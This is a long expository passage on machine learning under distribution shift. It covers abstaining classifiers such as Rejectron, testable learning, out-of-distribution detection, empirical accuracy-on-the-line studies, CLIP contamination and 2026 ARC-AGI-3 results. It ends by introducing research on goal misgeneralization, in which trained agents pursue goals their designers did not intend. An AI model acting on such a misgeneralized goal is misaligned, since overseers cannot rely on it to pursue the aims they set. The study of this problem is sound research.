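The learner receives n labelled examples from D and n unlabelled inputs from D'. It outputs a classifier h and a set of inputs on which it will answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, two things must be true:

- Inputs that the learner accepts and mislabels make up at most a fraction ε of D'.
- Inputs that the learner rejects make up at most a fraction ε of D.

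Goldwasser and colleagues call this PQ learning, after the letters they use for the two distributions. They count rejections on D, even though the old mail no longer matters, because no learner can promise to reject few inputs from D'. The training data might give no information about any of the messages in D'. The limit on D still rules out refusing everything.

Abstention would not be enough if the classifier could not see the unlabelled test inputs. Suppose a spam filter mislabels one old message in a thousand. A spammer who finds such a message can send it ten thousand times. Each copy looks as ordinary as the original, so the filter can detect the attack only from the number of copies among the test inputs.

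Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters. They trained on eight lowercase letters, then built a test set in which half the images were slightly altered copies of eight images that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain without advance access to the test inputs, had an error rate of 77% on this set and 0.8% on a test set that was half capital letters. A simple version of their method trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and rejects whatever is clearly new. With a suitable cutoff, it made few errors and few false rejections on both sets.

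### Rejectron, step by step

Their main algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the problem is realizable and that the labelling rule is the same under D and D'. It works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h in the hypothesis class H that makes no errors on the training examples.
2. Among the rules in H that agree with h on every training example, find the rival that disagrees with h on the most test inputs still accepted.
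3. If the rival disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, stop.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which h and the rival disagree, including inputs that have not arrived yet, and return to step 2.

Any program that finds the rule with the fewest training errors can carry out the search in step 2. We give it n + 1 copies of each training example with its correct label, and one copy of each accepted test input with the opposite of h's label. Misclassifying a single training example then adds n + 1 errors, which is more than the program could avoid on all the test inputs together, so the rule with the fewest errors is the strongest rival.

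The algorithm must stop because every round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. With ε = 0.1, there are fewer than ten rounds.

When the algorithm stops, h accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The true rule agrees with h on every training example, so it is always one of the possible rivals. If h accepted and mislabeled more than this fraction, the true rule would disagree with h on all of those inputs, and the search would have found a rival that disagreed with h on at least as many. The algorithm does not need to know which rival is the true rule.

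The algorithm also never rejects a training example, because h and its rivals agree on all of them. To conclude that it rejects little of D, we need to know that the rejected set is not too flexible. Fewer than 1/ε rivals, together with h, determine that set, and each rule from a class of VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about (2n)^d ways. A set this constrained is unlikely to miss every training example and still contain much of D. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of n fresh inputs from D that the algorithm rejects is at most

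(1/n) · ((2d/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

Allowing fewer errors therefore means more false rejections. The two limits are roughly equal when ε is √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)). With d = 1 and δ = 0.01, both limits are then about 5.4% for ten thousand examples of each kind and 0.65% for a million. These figures hold even if an adversary who knows h picks the test inputs one by one. The bounds for future inputs from D' are somewhat looser.

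Apart from logarithmic factors, the rates of errors and false rejections fall as √(d/n), whereas the error rate in ordinary learning without shift falls as d/n. Halving the rates therefore takes four times as much data under shift, compared with twice as much without it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can do better, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

For example, suppose that 100 rare inputs each have probability 1/10,000 under D, that D' is uniform over them, and that exactly one of them has the label 1. After 10,000 training examples, about 37 of the 100 are still unseen, and the exception has a 37% chance of being among them. If it is, the learner can either reject all 37, which make up 0.37% of D, or accept them all and err on 1% of D'. Ordinary learning theory would suggest an error of around 0.01%.

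### Five confident mistakes

Rejectron still relies on the true rule being in H. We can see what happens when it isn't by running Rejectron on the interleaved points (six odd-numbered training points labelled 0, six even-numbered test points labelled 1), with the threshold rules as H and ε = 0.1.

A threshold rule that fits the training points must assign 0 to point 1, the leftmost training point, and therefore to every point to its right. This leaves two labellings, "everything is 0" and "only point 0 is 1". They differ on point 0, which is a sixth of the test set, so the algorithm rejects that point. In the next round, no rival differs from h on the remaining test points, so the algorithm stops. It accepts those five points and wrongly labels them all 0.

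Disagreement among the rules in H can reveal uncertainty about which of them is right, but not that all of them are wrong. Suppose we add the rule "1 on even points, 0 on odd points" to H. It fits the training data and disagrees with h on every test point that h labels 0, so the algorithm now rejects all six test points and makes no errors. The VC dimension rises only from 1 to 2. But we knew which rule to add, and someone who doesn't know has to use a much richer class, which raises d and therefore the number of examples needed.

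Small departures from the assumption can also cause a larger rate of errors or rejections. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule in H errs on a fraction η of both D and D', no learner can guarantee that its errors on D' and its rejections on D are both below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this limit is 5%. Rejectron comes close to the limit if it gives the training examples less weight.

### Safe but possibly useless

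If the new office receives only Portuguese mail, a filter can satisfy both conditions by passing every message to a person. It makes no errors and saves no work. How much a PQ learner rejects depends partly on the total variation distance between D and D', which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs:

rejections on D' ≤ rejections on D + TV(D, D')

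This holds because we can produce a draw from D' by taking a draw from D and replacing it with probability TV(D, D'). If a tenth of the new mail is Portuguese and the rest is like the old mail, the distance is 0.1, so the filter's rejection rate is at most about 10 percentage points higher on the new mail than on the old. If D and D' have no inputs in common, the distance is 1 and the bound allows the learner to reject everything.

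Rejectron can still label inputs that D could not have produced, if all the rules in H that fit the training data agree on them. Suppose a threshold learner has seen the label 1 at position 3 and the label 0 at position 7, and all the test inputs lie to the left of position 3, where D never produces any. Every threshold that fits the training data labels them 1, so Rejectron accepts them all.

The distance can also make the problem look worse than it is. When invoices grow from a fiftieth of the mail to a third, TV(D, D') is 0.31, but no message has become more than about 17 times as likely. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the rejection rate on D' is then at most 17 times the rate on D. A filter that rejects 0.1% of the old mail therefore rejects at most 1.7% of the new.

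Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on abstention instead. An error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. For each choice of test inputs to skip, their learner considers the highest total cost that any rule consistent with the training data could cause, and it picks the choice for which this is lowest. With n examples of each kind, its expected cost per test input is at most

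c · TV(D, D') + 2d · log₂(3n)/n

The proof compares the learner with one that can identify the test inputs D could not account for and abstains on exactly those. The learner picks the option with the best worst case, and abstaining on those inputs is one of its options, so its worst case is at least as good. If an abstention counts as a tenth of an error, a tenth of the mail is Portuguese, d is 1 and n is ten thousand, the expected loss is at most 0.013. The part of the bound that doesn't come from the shift falls as d/n, as in ordinary learning. This is faster than the rate for PQ learning because abstentions count only on the test inputs. But the bound covers only the average loss, and a guarantee that holds with high probability needs an extra term of around c/√n.

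Kalai and Kanade warn that a simpler policy, abstaining whenever two rules that fit the training data disagree, can reject every test input even when D' equals D. Suppose H contains every rule that labels one point on a line 1 and all other points 0. Any point the learner hasn't seen could be the exception, so the policy rejects every new point. Yet answering 0 everywhere makes at most one error on any set of distinct points. It is better to base abstention on how many errors a single rival rule could cause at once, as both algorithms do.

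A classifier may also abstain mainly on people who are missing from the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite classifiers that predict gender from photographs and fail on dark-skinned faces. They recommend collecting better data, or not using machine learning at all, rather than letting such a classifier abstain.

### The computing time

None of these bounds limits the time needed to find a rival. Rejectron searches for the rule with the fewest errors on a set of examples that usually no rule fits perfectly, and this search is NP-hard even for some very simple classes.

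PQ learning doesn't require that much. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, prove that it is exactly as hard as reliable learning. A reliable learner must almost never make one kind of error, such as false alarms, and should make as few of the other kind as that allows. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first separates the inputs that h labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it repeatedly trains a detector that flags new inputs but almost never flags old ones, and it rejects whatever the detector flags.

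Reliable learning is still hard for simple rules. A conjunction, such as "spam if there is a link and the sender is unknown", requires several features at once and is easy to learn without shift. But an efficient PQ learner for conjunctions would give an efficient ordinary learner for DNF formulas, which label a message spam if it satisfies any one of several conjunctions. Whether an efficient learner for DNF formulas exists is a long-standing open problem.

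### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner refuse the whole test set instead of single inputs. Two conditions must each hold with high probability: if the learner accepts, its error on D' is at most ε, and if D' equals D, it accepts. When D' differs even slightly from D, the learner may refuse, so a little Portuguese mail could lead it to refuse all the mail in the test set.

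One of their tests applies to halfspaces through the origin, which label an input according to whether a weighted sum of its features is positive. With enough training data, the learner can estimate the boundary to within a small angle, so only the labels of inputs in a thin wedge around it are uncertain. The learner counts the test inputs in the wedge and accepts if there are few.

For more complicated rules, the learner compares D with the test inputs on the averages of the features and of products of a few features. If the averages match, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and predicts with the polynomial's sign. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching averages ensure that polynomials close on D are also close on D'. The true rule has to lie between two polynomials that are close together on D, though it need not be a polynomial itself.

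These algorithms assume nothing about D', but they require D to have a convenient form, such as a normal distribution or independent fair coin flips for each feature. Even then, testable learning can be much slower than ordinary learning. For convex regions under a normal distribution with N features, the time rises from around 2^√N to around 2^N. For N = 100, that is about a thousand steps versus 10^30, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

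A PQ learner can easily be turned into a testable one, which refuses the whole test set if the PQ learner rejects too much of it. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that, conversely, a testable learner that works for every D can be used to build a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in data and time.

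When the testable learner accepts, its classifier meets the requirements for a PQ learner without rejecting any inputs. When it refuses, it has detected a difference between two batches of inputs, and the construction uses this to judge single inputs. Suppose the learner accepts 90% of batches of 100 old messages but only 40% of batches of 100 new ones. If we replace the old messages in a batch with new ones, one at a time, the acceptance rate falls by 50 percentage points over 100 replacements. At least one replacement must therefore lower it by half a percentage point or more, so whether the learner accepts gives a little information about whether the message at that position is old or new.

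The algorithm combines many such weak signals to divide the inputs into regions, and treats each region in one of three ways:

- Where the testable learner accepts, it uses the classifier that the learner supplies.
- Where new inputs vastly outnumber old ones, it rejects.
- Where old inputs vastly outnumber new ones, it gives any answer, since few test inputs fall there.

The classifier rejects at most a fraction ε of D, because each region it rejects has at most ε times as much probability under D as under D'.

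Hardness results also carry over through this equivalence. With no assumption about D, testable learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas. In the same paper, Klivans and colleagues get around this for halfspaces by letting the learner request labels for inputs it chooses before it sees the test set. The learner can then locate the boundary precisely, and it answers only for inputs far enough from that boundary.

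### Filtering out the unfamiliar inputs

The other way to avoid the hardness results is to assume a convenient D, as in testable learning, but still judge each input separately. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) does this with a filter. The method first trains a classifier on D. Then, among the inputs that the classifier labels 1, it looks for a polynomial that is much larger on average for test inputs than for training inputs. It rejects the inputs where this polynomial is extreme, and repeats the search until it finds no such polynomial. It treats the inputs labeled 0 in the same way. Every step removes far more of D' than of D, so the filter rejects only a small part of D in total.

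The table compares running times for N features, with a fixed error and rejection rate:

| Labelling rules | Form of D | Earlier algorithms | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF formulas of size s | Independent fair coin flips | about N^√s | about N^(log² s) |
| Quadratic inequalities | Independent fair coin flips | about 2^N | polynomial in N |
| Functions of a few halfspaces | Log-concave (includes the normal distribution) | none | polynomial in N |

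The filter needs a good rule in H, though not a perfect one. Its guarantee depends on the rule with the lowest joint error, λ. If the filter may reject a fraction r of D, its error on D' is at most that rule's error on D', plus 1/r times the sum of the rule's training error and the lowest training error in H, plus ε. If the same rule is also best on D and errs on 1% of each distribution, then with r = 10% the bound is 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.1, or 21%, plus ε. The bound is too weak to be useful for the interleaved points, where every threshold rule has a joint error of at least 5/6.

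### Stopping in the middle of a task

Declining to answer is more complicated when each action affects what comes next. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, study a learner that imitates an expert, such as a driver. It has recordings of the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only of the situations in a test environment. Dashcam videos from a new city, for example, show where expert drivers went but not how they moved the steering wheel. The learner must stop only rarely in the training environment, and in the test environment it must do almost as well as the expert until it stops.

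One could run Rejectron at every time step, but the small risks add up. For tasks of 1,000 steps, the resulting bound on the number of recordings is about a million times as high as for a single step. Goel and colleagues avoid this by judging whole runs. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) that fits the training recordings, along with a small set of validators, which are other policies that also fit them. It follows the chosen policy and stops when a validator would act differently.

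A few validators are enough because of a symmetry. Suppose an opponent draws a policy at random from those that fit the recordings, and the learner draws 19 validators from the same distribution. The 20 policies are interchangeable, so on any recorded run, the opponent's policy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of being the first of them to depart from the chosen policy. A standard theorem about two-player games then implies that some way of drawing validators works against every policy that fits the recordings, including the expert's. The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies.

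As in PQ learning, the basic guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, though Goel and colleagues also prove weaker versions for when it isn't. The guarantee also counts only losses incurred before the learner stops, so it doesn't distinguish a car that pulls over in a blizzard, which may be safe, from one that stops in the fast lane, which is not.

### Recognizing the unfamiliar without having seen it

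All these methods except the one with label queries need unlabelled test inputs before they decide what to reject. But many practical systems train only on familiar inputs and have to recognize unfamiliar ones as they arrive, a task called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when a learner can approach the lowest possible error on this task, whatever the unfamiliar inputs are.

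A classifier cannot, in general, learn to reject unfamiliar inputs if they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose the same advertisement can appear in both familiar and unfamiliar mail. The best policy is to accept it if 1% of the mail is unfamiliar and to reject it if 99% is. The learner has no information about the unfamiliar mail or its share of the total, so any policy it learns will be wrong in one of these cases.

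Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for many classes of finite VC dimension. This is true of any such class in which every input is flagged as unfamiliar by at least one rule and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. A rule that accepts only the training inputs may reject most of the familiar inputs still to come, but accepting more risks including the very regions where unfamiliar inputs will appear. For standard neural networks, they find that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove further impossibility theorems for the measures of success practitioners commonly use.

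Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and then show which assumptions avoid it. If the only assumption is that the two kinds of input don't overlap, the learner fails even with no restriction on its rules and however many examples it has. If every unfamiliar input is also more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can use a rule that accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also lie within a region of known size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs. Detection is also possible if there is a known limit on how abruptly the probability density of either kind of input can change.

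The interleaved points are one unit apart, so a learner given τ = 0.9 would reject all six test points without access to any of them in advance. Rejectron, which had all six in advance but compared only threshold rules, accepted five.

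## Trained models on unfamiliar test data

The guarantees so far all depend on some regularity continuing beyond the training data. To study whether a regularity does continue, researchers train models on one dataset and test them on another.

### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern vision networks. For each pair of distributions D and D', they trained many models on examples from D, then plotted each model's accuracy on new examples from D against its accuracy on examples from D'. Some shifts were natural, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Others came from repeating the procedure that had produced an earlier test set, which yields slightly different images.

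On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. The last column of the table gives R², the share of the variation in test accuracy that the line accounts for. Existing theory allowed the points to scatter widely. The domain adaptation bound, for example, only limits how far a model's test error can exceed its training error.

| Training data | Test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
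| CIFAR-10 (small images of ten kinds of object) | A reproduction of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Its test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) | A reproduction of its test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after earlier training on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
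| Wildlife photographs only | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

These fits use the probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2.

Models usually did worse on D' than on D, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved it along the same line. Pretraining on ImageNet put models on a different line for wildlife photographs, but not for satellite images. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a model cope with new camera positions, which matter less for satellite images because they are always taken from above.

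They also give a simple model in which such a line appears. Each of two classes has a normal distribution in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the class centres by α and the spread of each class by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. With so many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one direction that a given linear classifier uses, so this move hardly affects the classifier's accuracy. The shift therefore multiplies every linear classifier's accuracy on the probit scale by about α/γ. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on D has about 81.5% on D', and one with 99% has about 94.8%.

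This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a direction that makes it fail. The coloured digits are similar, because the shift reverses the feature that an ordinary network relies on. Accuracy on D is a good guide to accuracy on D' only if the shift does not single out the features that models use.

### Where the line breaks or reverses

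Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, and the test images come from a new hospital with different staining and imaging methods. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% on those from the new one. Similarly, the income models trained on Californians had almost equal accuracies in California but very different ones in Texas. Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images gave a poor fit too, with an R² of 0.44. As the simple model predicts, the fit was better, with an R² of 0.93, when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

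Florian Wenzel and colleagues later found several kinds of relation between the two accuracies, but no dataset where one fell as the other rose. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did find such cases, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starting points, for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within almost every group that shared a network, models with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new one. The trend disappeared when they pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, which is closer to how earlier studies had chosen their models. They also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets. On such data, picking the model with the highest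 accuracy on D means discarding the models that do best on D'.

Wrong labels can cause the same reversal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was correlated with the object to be recognized. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label, networks with higher accuracy on D tended to have lower accuracy on D'. The two accuracies rose together when the labels were clean and, less closely, when the labels were noisy but the networks did not fit all of them.

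To memorize a wrong label, a network has to use features that are irrelevant to the task. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of a score, and memorization has given it a weight of 0.1 on each of many irrelevant features. If the shift lowers each of these features by 0.5, the score falls by 1 with 20 such features and by 5 with 100, so an image that scored 3 keeps its predicted label in the first case but not in the second. More training data can make this worse, because the same rate of labelling errors then produces more wrong labels to memorize. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on D but lowered it on D'.

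### Has a broadly trained model seen the test before?

OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP learned to match images with captions by training on 400 million pairs from the web. It recognizes objects in sketches far better than earlier networks trained on ImageNet's photographs. One explanation is that varied data taught it what objects look like in any style. Another is that the web contains plenty of sketches, so sketches are hardly a shift for CLIP.

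In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested the second explanation by removing training images and retraining. They started with about 200 million web images plus ImageNet, and removed 8.3 million that were more similar to some image in a standard sketch test than any ImageNet image was. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Based on the trend among networks trained on ImageNet alone, a model with the same accuracy on photographs would score about 14%. Close copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

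But sketches of other things remained in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They hand-labelled 19,000 web images as photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or unclear cases, and used these labels to build classifiers that could sort the rest. Then they trained CLIP on 57 million images of different kinds and tested it on collections that they had cleaned in the same way:

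| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random images from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained no renditions. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

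CLIP can recognize a sketch of a dog without having seen one in training, but it needs to have seen sketches of other objects. It may combine what it learned about dogs from photographs with what it learned about sketches from those other objects, although the 2023 study left open whether it does. If so, its training data would resemble the weather records from which one can predict the risk of lightning on warm wet days without any records of such days. Training on photographs also helped by itself. An accuracy of 17.8% is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories, and models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

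Older tests may reveal little about how large models handle unfamiliar data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks are not well separated, and suggested that CLIP's training data may already contain material similar to the test data.

### Longer inputs and new combinations

Nobody can write down the exact rule for recognizing a dog, so it is hard to check whether CLIP has learned it. Artificial tasks avoid this problem. Suppose the right answer is 1 if a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. One program stores a single bit and flips it each time it reads a 1. Another counts the 1s and looks up the answer in a table that covers counts from 0 to 10. If no training sequence has more than ten symbols, both programs are perfect on D, but the table has no entry for a sequence with eleven 1s. A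 network trained on these sequences could have learned something like either program.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues studied such tasks with 20,910 models, testing them on sequences longer than those in training. *Exactness at Inference* reports that the type of network predicted whether a model would generalize. In some cases, the networks had enough capacity but achieved only trivial success, regardless of the amount of data or training time.

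Trained models have similar trouble with new combinations of familiar parts. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, made puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle showed an object and a code for an action, such as moving the object in a certain direction, and the network had to draw the result. The object's shape, its colour and the action each had two possible values, which makes eight combinations. The training data contained one combination and the three that differ from it in one variable. If the three variables had separate effects that added up, these four combinations would be enough to determine the other four.

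Three standard types of network did well on new puzzles with familiar combinations. On combinations that differed from the nearest training combination in one respect, the best of them, a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models), drew 40% of the pictures correctly, and the other two drew at most 10% correctly. On the one combination that differed in two respects, none of them drew any pictures correctly.

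Dimitriadis and Samothrakis then built a network that copies pixels from the input to the output and tends to move whole rows and columns together. It reached 100% on the hardest combination. But when the actions were rotations instead of movements, the same network solved only part of the easier test and failed to generalize to the harder one. It succeeded on movements because of a regularity that its designers had built in. Even on movements, its internal features did not divide the puzzle into clear, reusable parts, so a perfect score on new combinations doesn't prove that a network has learned such parts.

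These networks were small, with about four to six million parameters, and were trained only on these puzzles. Their failures show that they did not learn the right rule from the training data, but don't show what a model with much broader training would do.

### Must a model represent the rule exactly?

*Exactness at Inference* (September 2026) offers one explanation for all these failures. It argues that a model generalizes beyond its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. In the example of odd and even counts, the program with one bit of memory has that structure and the table doesn't. A formula that computes a probability exactly also meets the condition, even though its output isn't a yes or no, but a network that approximates a rule and rounds its output to 0 or 1 does not.

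The paper illustrates this with small ReLU networks, which approximate the curve x² by joining straight segments. Increasing the training points from 5 to 150 cut the largest error within the training range from about 0.40 to 0.05, mostly by placing the joints between segments better. But a network that follows x² up to x = 3 and then continues in a straight line with slope 6 is wrong by 1 at x = 4 and by 100 at x = 13.

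The argument also fits the puzzle experiments, where the only network to succeed had part of the right structure built in. But it is too strong as a claim about useful accuracy. The error of 1 at x = 4 may be acceptable, and Adcock and colleagues proved that approximations to sufficiently smooth functions can become arbitrarily accurate well outside the training range. Probably none of Miller and colleagues' image classifiers represented its labelling rule exactly, yet much of their accuracy carried over to new data. *Exactness at Inference* states that its criterion is not about accuracy. But if the argument concerns only answers that are exactly right at any distance from the training data, it is nearly true by definition.

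Exactness also doesn't help a learner choose between rules. The obvious spam rule and its contrary are both exact and fit the same five messages. The paper claims that a model restricted to an exact class of rules can identify the distant questions whose answers are determined by its training data. In one of its experiments, such a model identified 56.3% of distant questions as settled in this way, while groups of ordinary networks gave confident wrong answers to those questions. This works only if the true rule belongs to the class, which is why Rejectron made confident mistakes on the interleaved points.

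The paper's most testable idea is that, in a system with several parts, an answer inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. A fitted component is one that approximates its training data. Modern language models consist largely of such components, so their results on unfamiliar puzzles are relevant to this idea.

### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation released a new version of its ARC puzzles in March 2026, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle, or environment, is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens, over a series of increasingly difficult levels.

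The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number a fairly typical successful human needed, and squares the ratio. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. At release, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, the picture was very different:

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's system |
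|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from two articles in The Decoder, *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For November, Faisal (2026) gives the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

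The setups differ in what a model can remember. With the standard setup that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the adapted setup with the top score, and it clearly made a large difference. But the model still had to work out the rules of each game, which better memory doesn't reveal. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, considers such settings fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3.

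In an early test, hand-written strategies for particular games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one environment from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without them.

GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that answers inherit the limits of fitted components. According to ARC Prize, the model wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Supporters of the exactness argument could reply that the written rules were exact, but a fitted network wrote those rules and, as far as outsiders can observe, also read and applied them. (ARC Prize cannot check whether a developer runs other tools behind its interface.) Whatever limits the network had, they barely affected its performance in these games.

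The result doesn't show that a model can cope with an unfamiliar situation on the first try. Every action in ARC-AGI-3 has a visible consequence, so the player is more like a learner who receives corrections than a filter that sorts a month of mail before anyone checks it. Mistakes also do little harm, since a wrong move lowers the score only slightly and some games have an undo button.

### Did developers train for the format?

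To keep the test unfamiliar, the organizers made only 25 of the 135 environments public and deliberately used different mechanics in the 110 private ones. They also compared environments by the programs that solve them. They considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar games. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) had already warned in *ARC Prize 2025* that reasoning models' performance depends on how well their knowledge covers a domain, which creates new forms of contamination. There was evidence of this with the earlier ARC puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta,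 although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The organizers believe that developers, intentionally or not, had trained models on so many ARC-like tasks that the models hardly needed to adapt to new ones.

The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 is less direct. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The model beat its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by a much smaller margin on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern consistent with training on the genre, though it cannot show what data Anthropic used.

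Results from the ARC-AGI-3 competition suggest that leaked puzzles do not explain all of the progress. Entrants' programs had to run offline and solve a more closely guarded set of environments, and Faisal reports that the winning team scored 72.56%. But the teams built their programs for this benchmark, so the result does not show how a system would do on a format its developers had not prepared for.

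Training on the format would make the shift smaller. If a developer trains on many games that resemble the private ones, each private game is still new, but the distribution of games has barely changed. Success then resembles ordinary generalization, except that each example is a whole game instead of a single message. It is still a considerable achievement, because the model has to learn the rules of every game from scratch.

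### From a sample of shifts to all shifts

We can estimate how well such a result generalizes by treating the test environments as a random sample. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private environments. If these are drawn at random from all the environments the designers might produce, and a model solves all 55, we can be 95% confident that it would solve at least 94.7% of the rest. A model with a lower success rate would have less than a 5% chance of solving all 55. This estimate doesn't apply to environments the designers would never produce, such as games with other players, games that take a month or games in which the first mistake is fatal.

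The straight lines in Miller and colleagues' plots have the same limitation. Researchers can create many mild shifts by making new test sets with old procedures. If most benchmarks contain mild shifts, accuracy on D will predict accuracy on most benchmarks, but it may still not predict accuracy at the next hospital.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the training methods that do best on one benchmark of whether models rely on misleading correlations often do poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand, which requires knowing something about D' in advance.

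## A game agent and a moved coin: whether aims extend as skills do

A player who misjudges the goal of an ARC-AGI-3 game soon notices that the level hasn't ended and can try something else. An agent that has finished training often gets no such signal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when such an agent has learned a goal its designers didn't intend.

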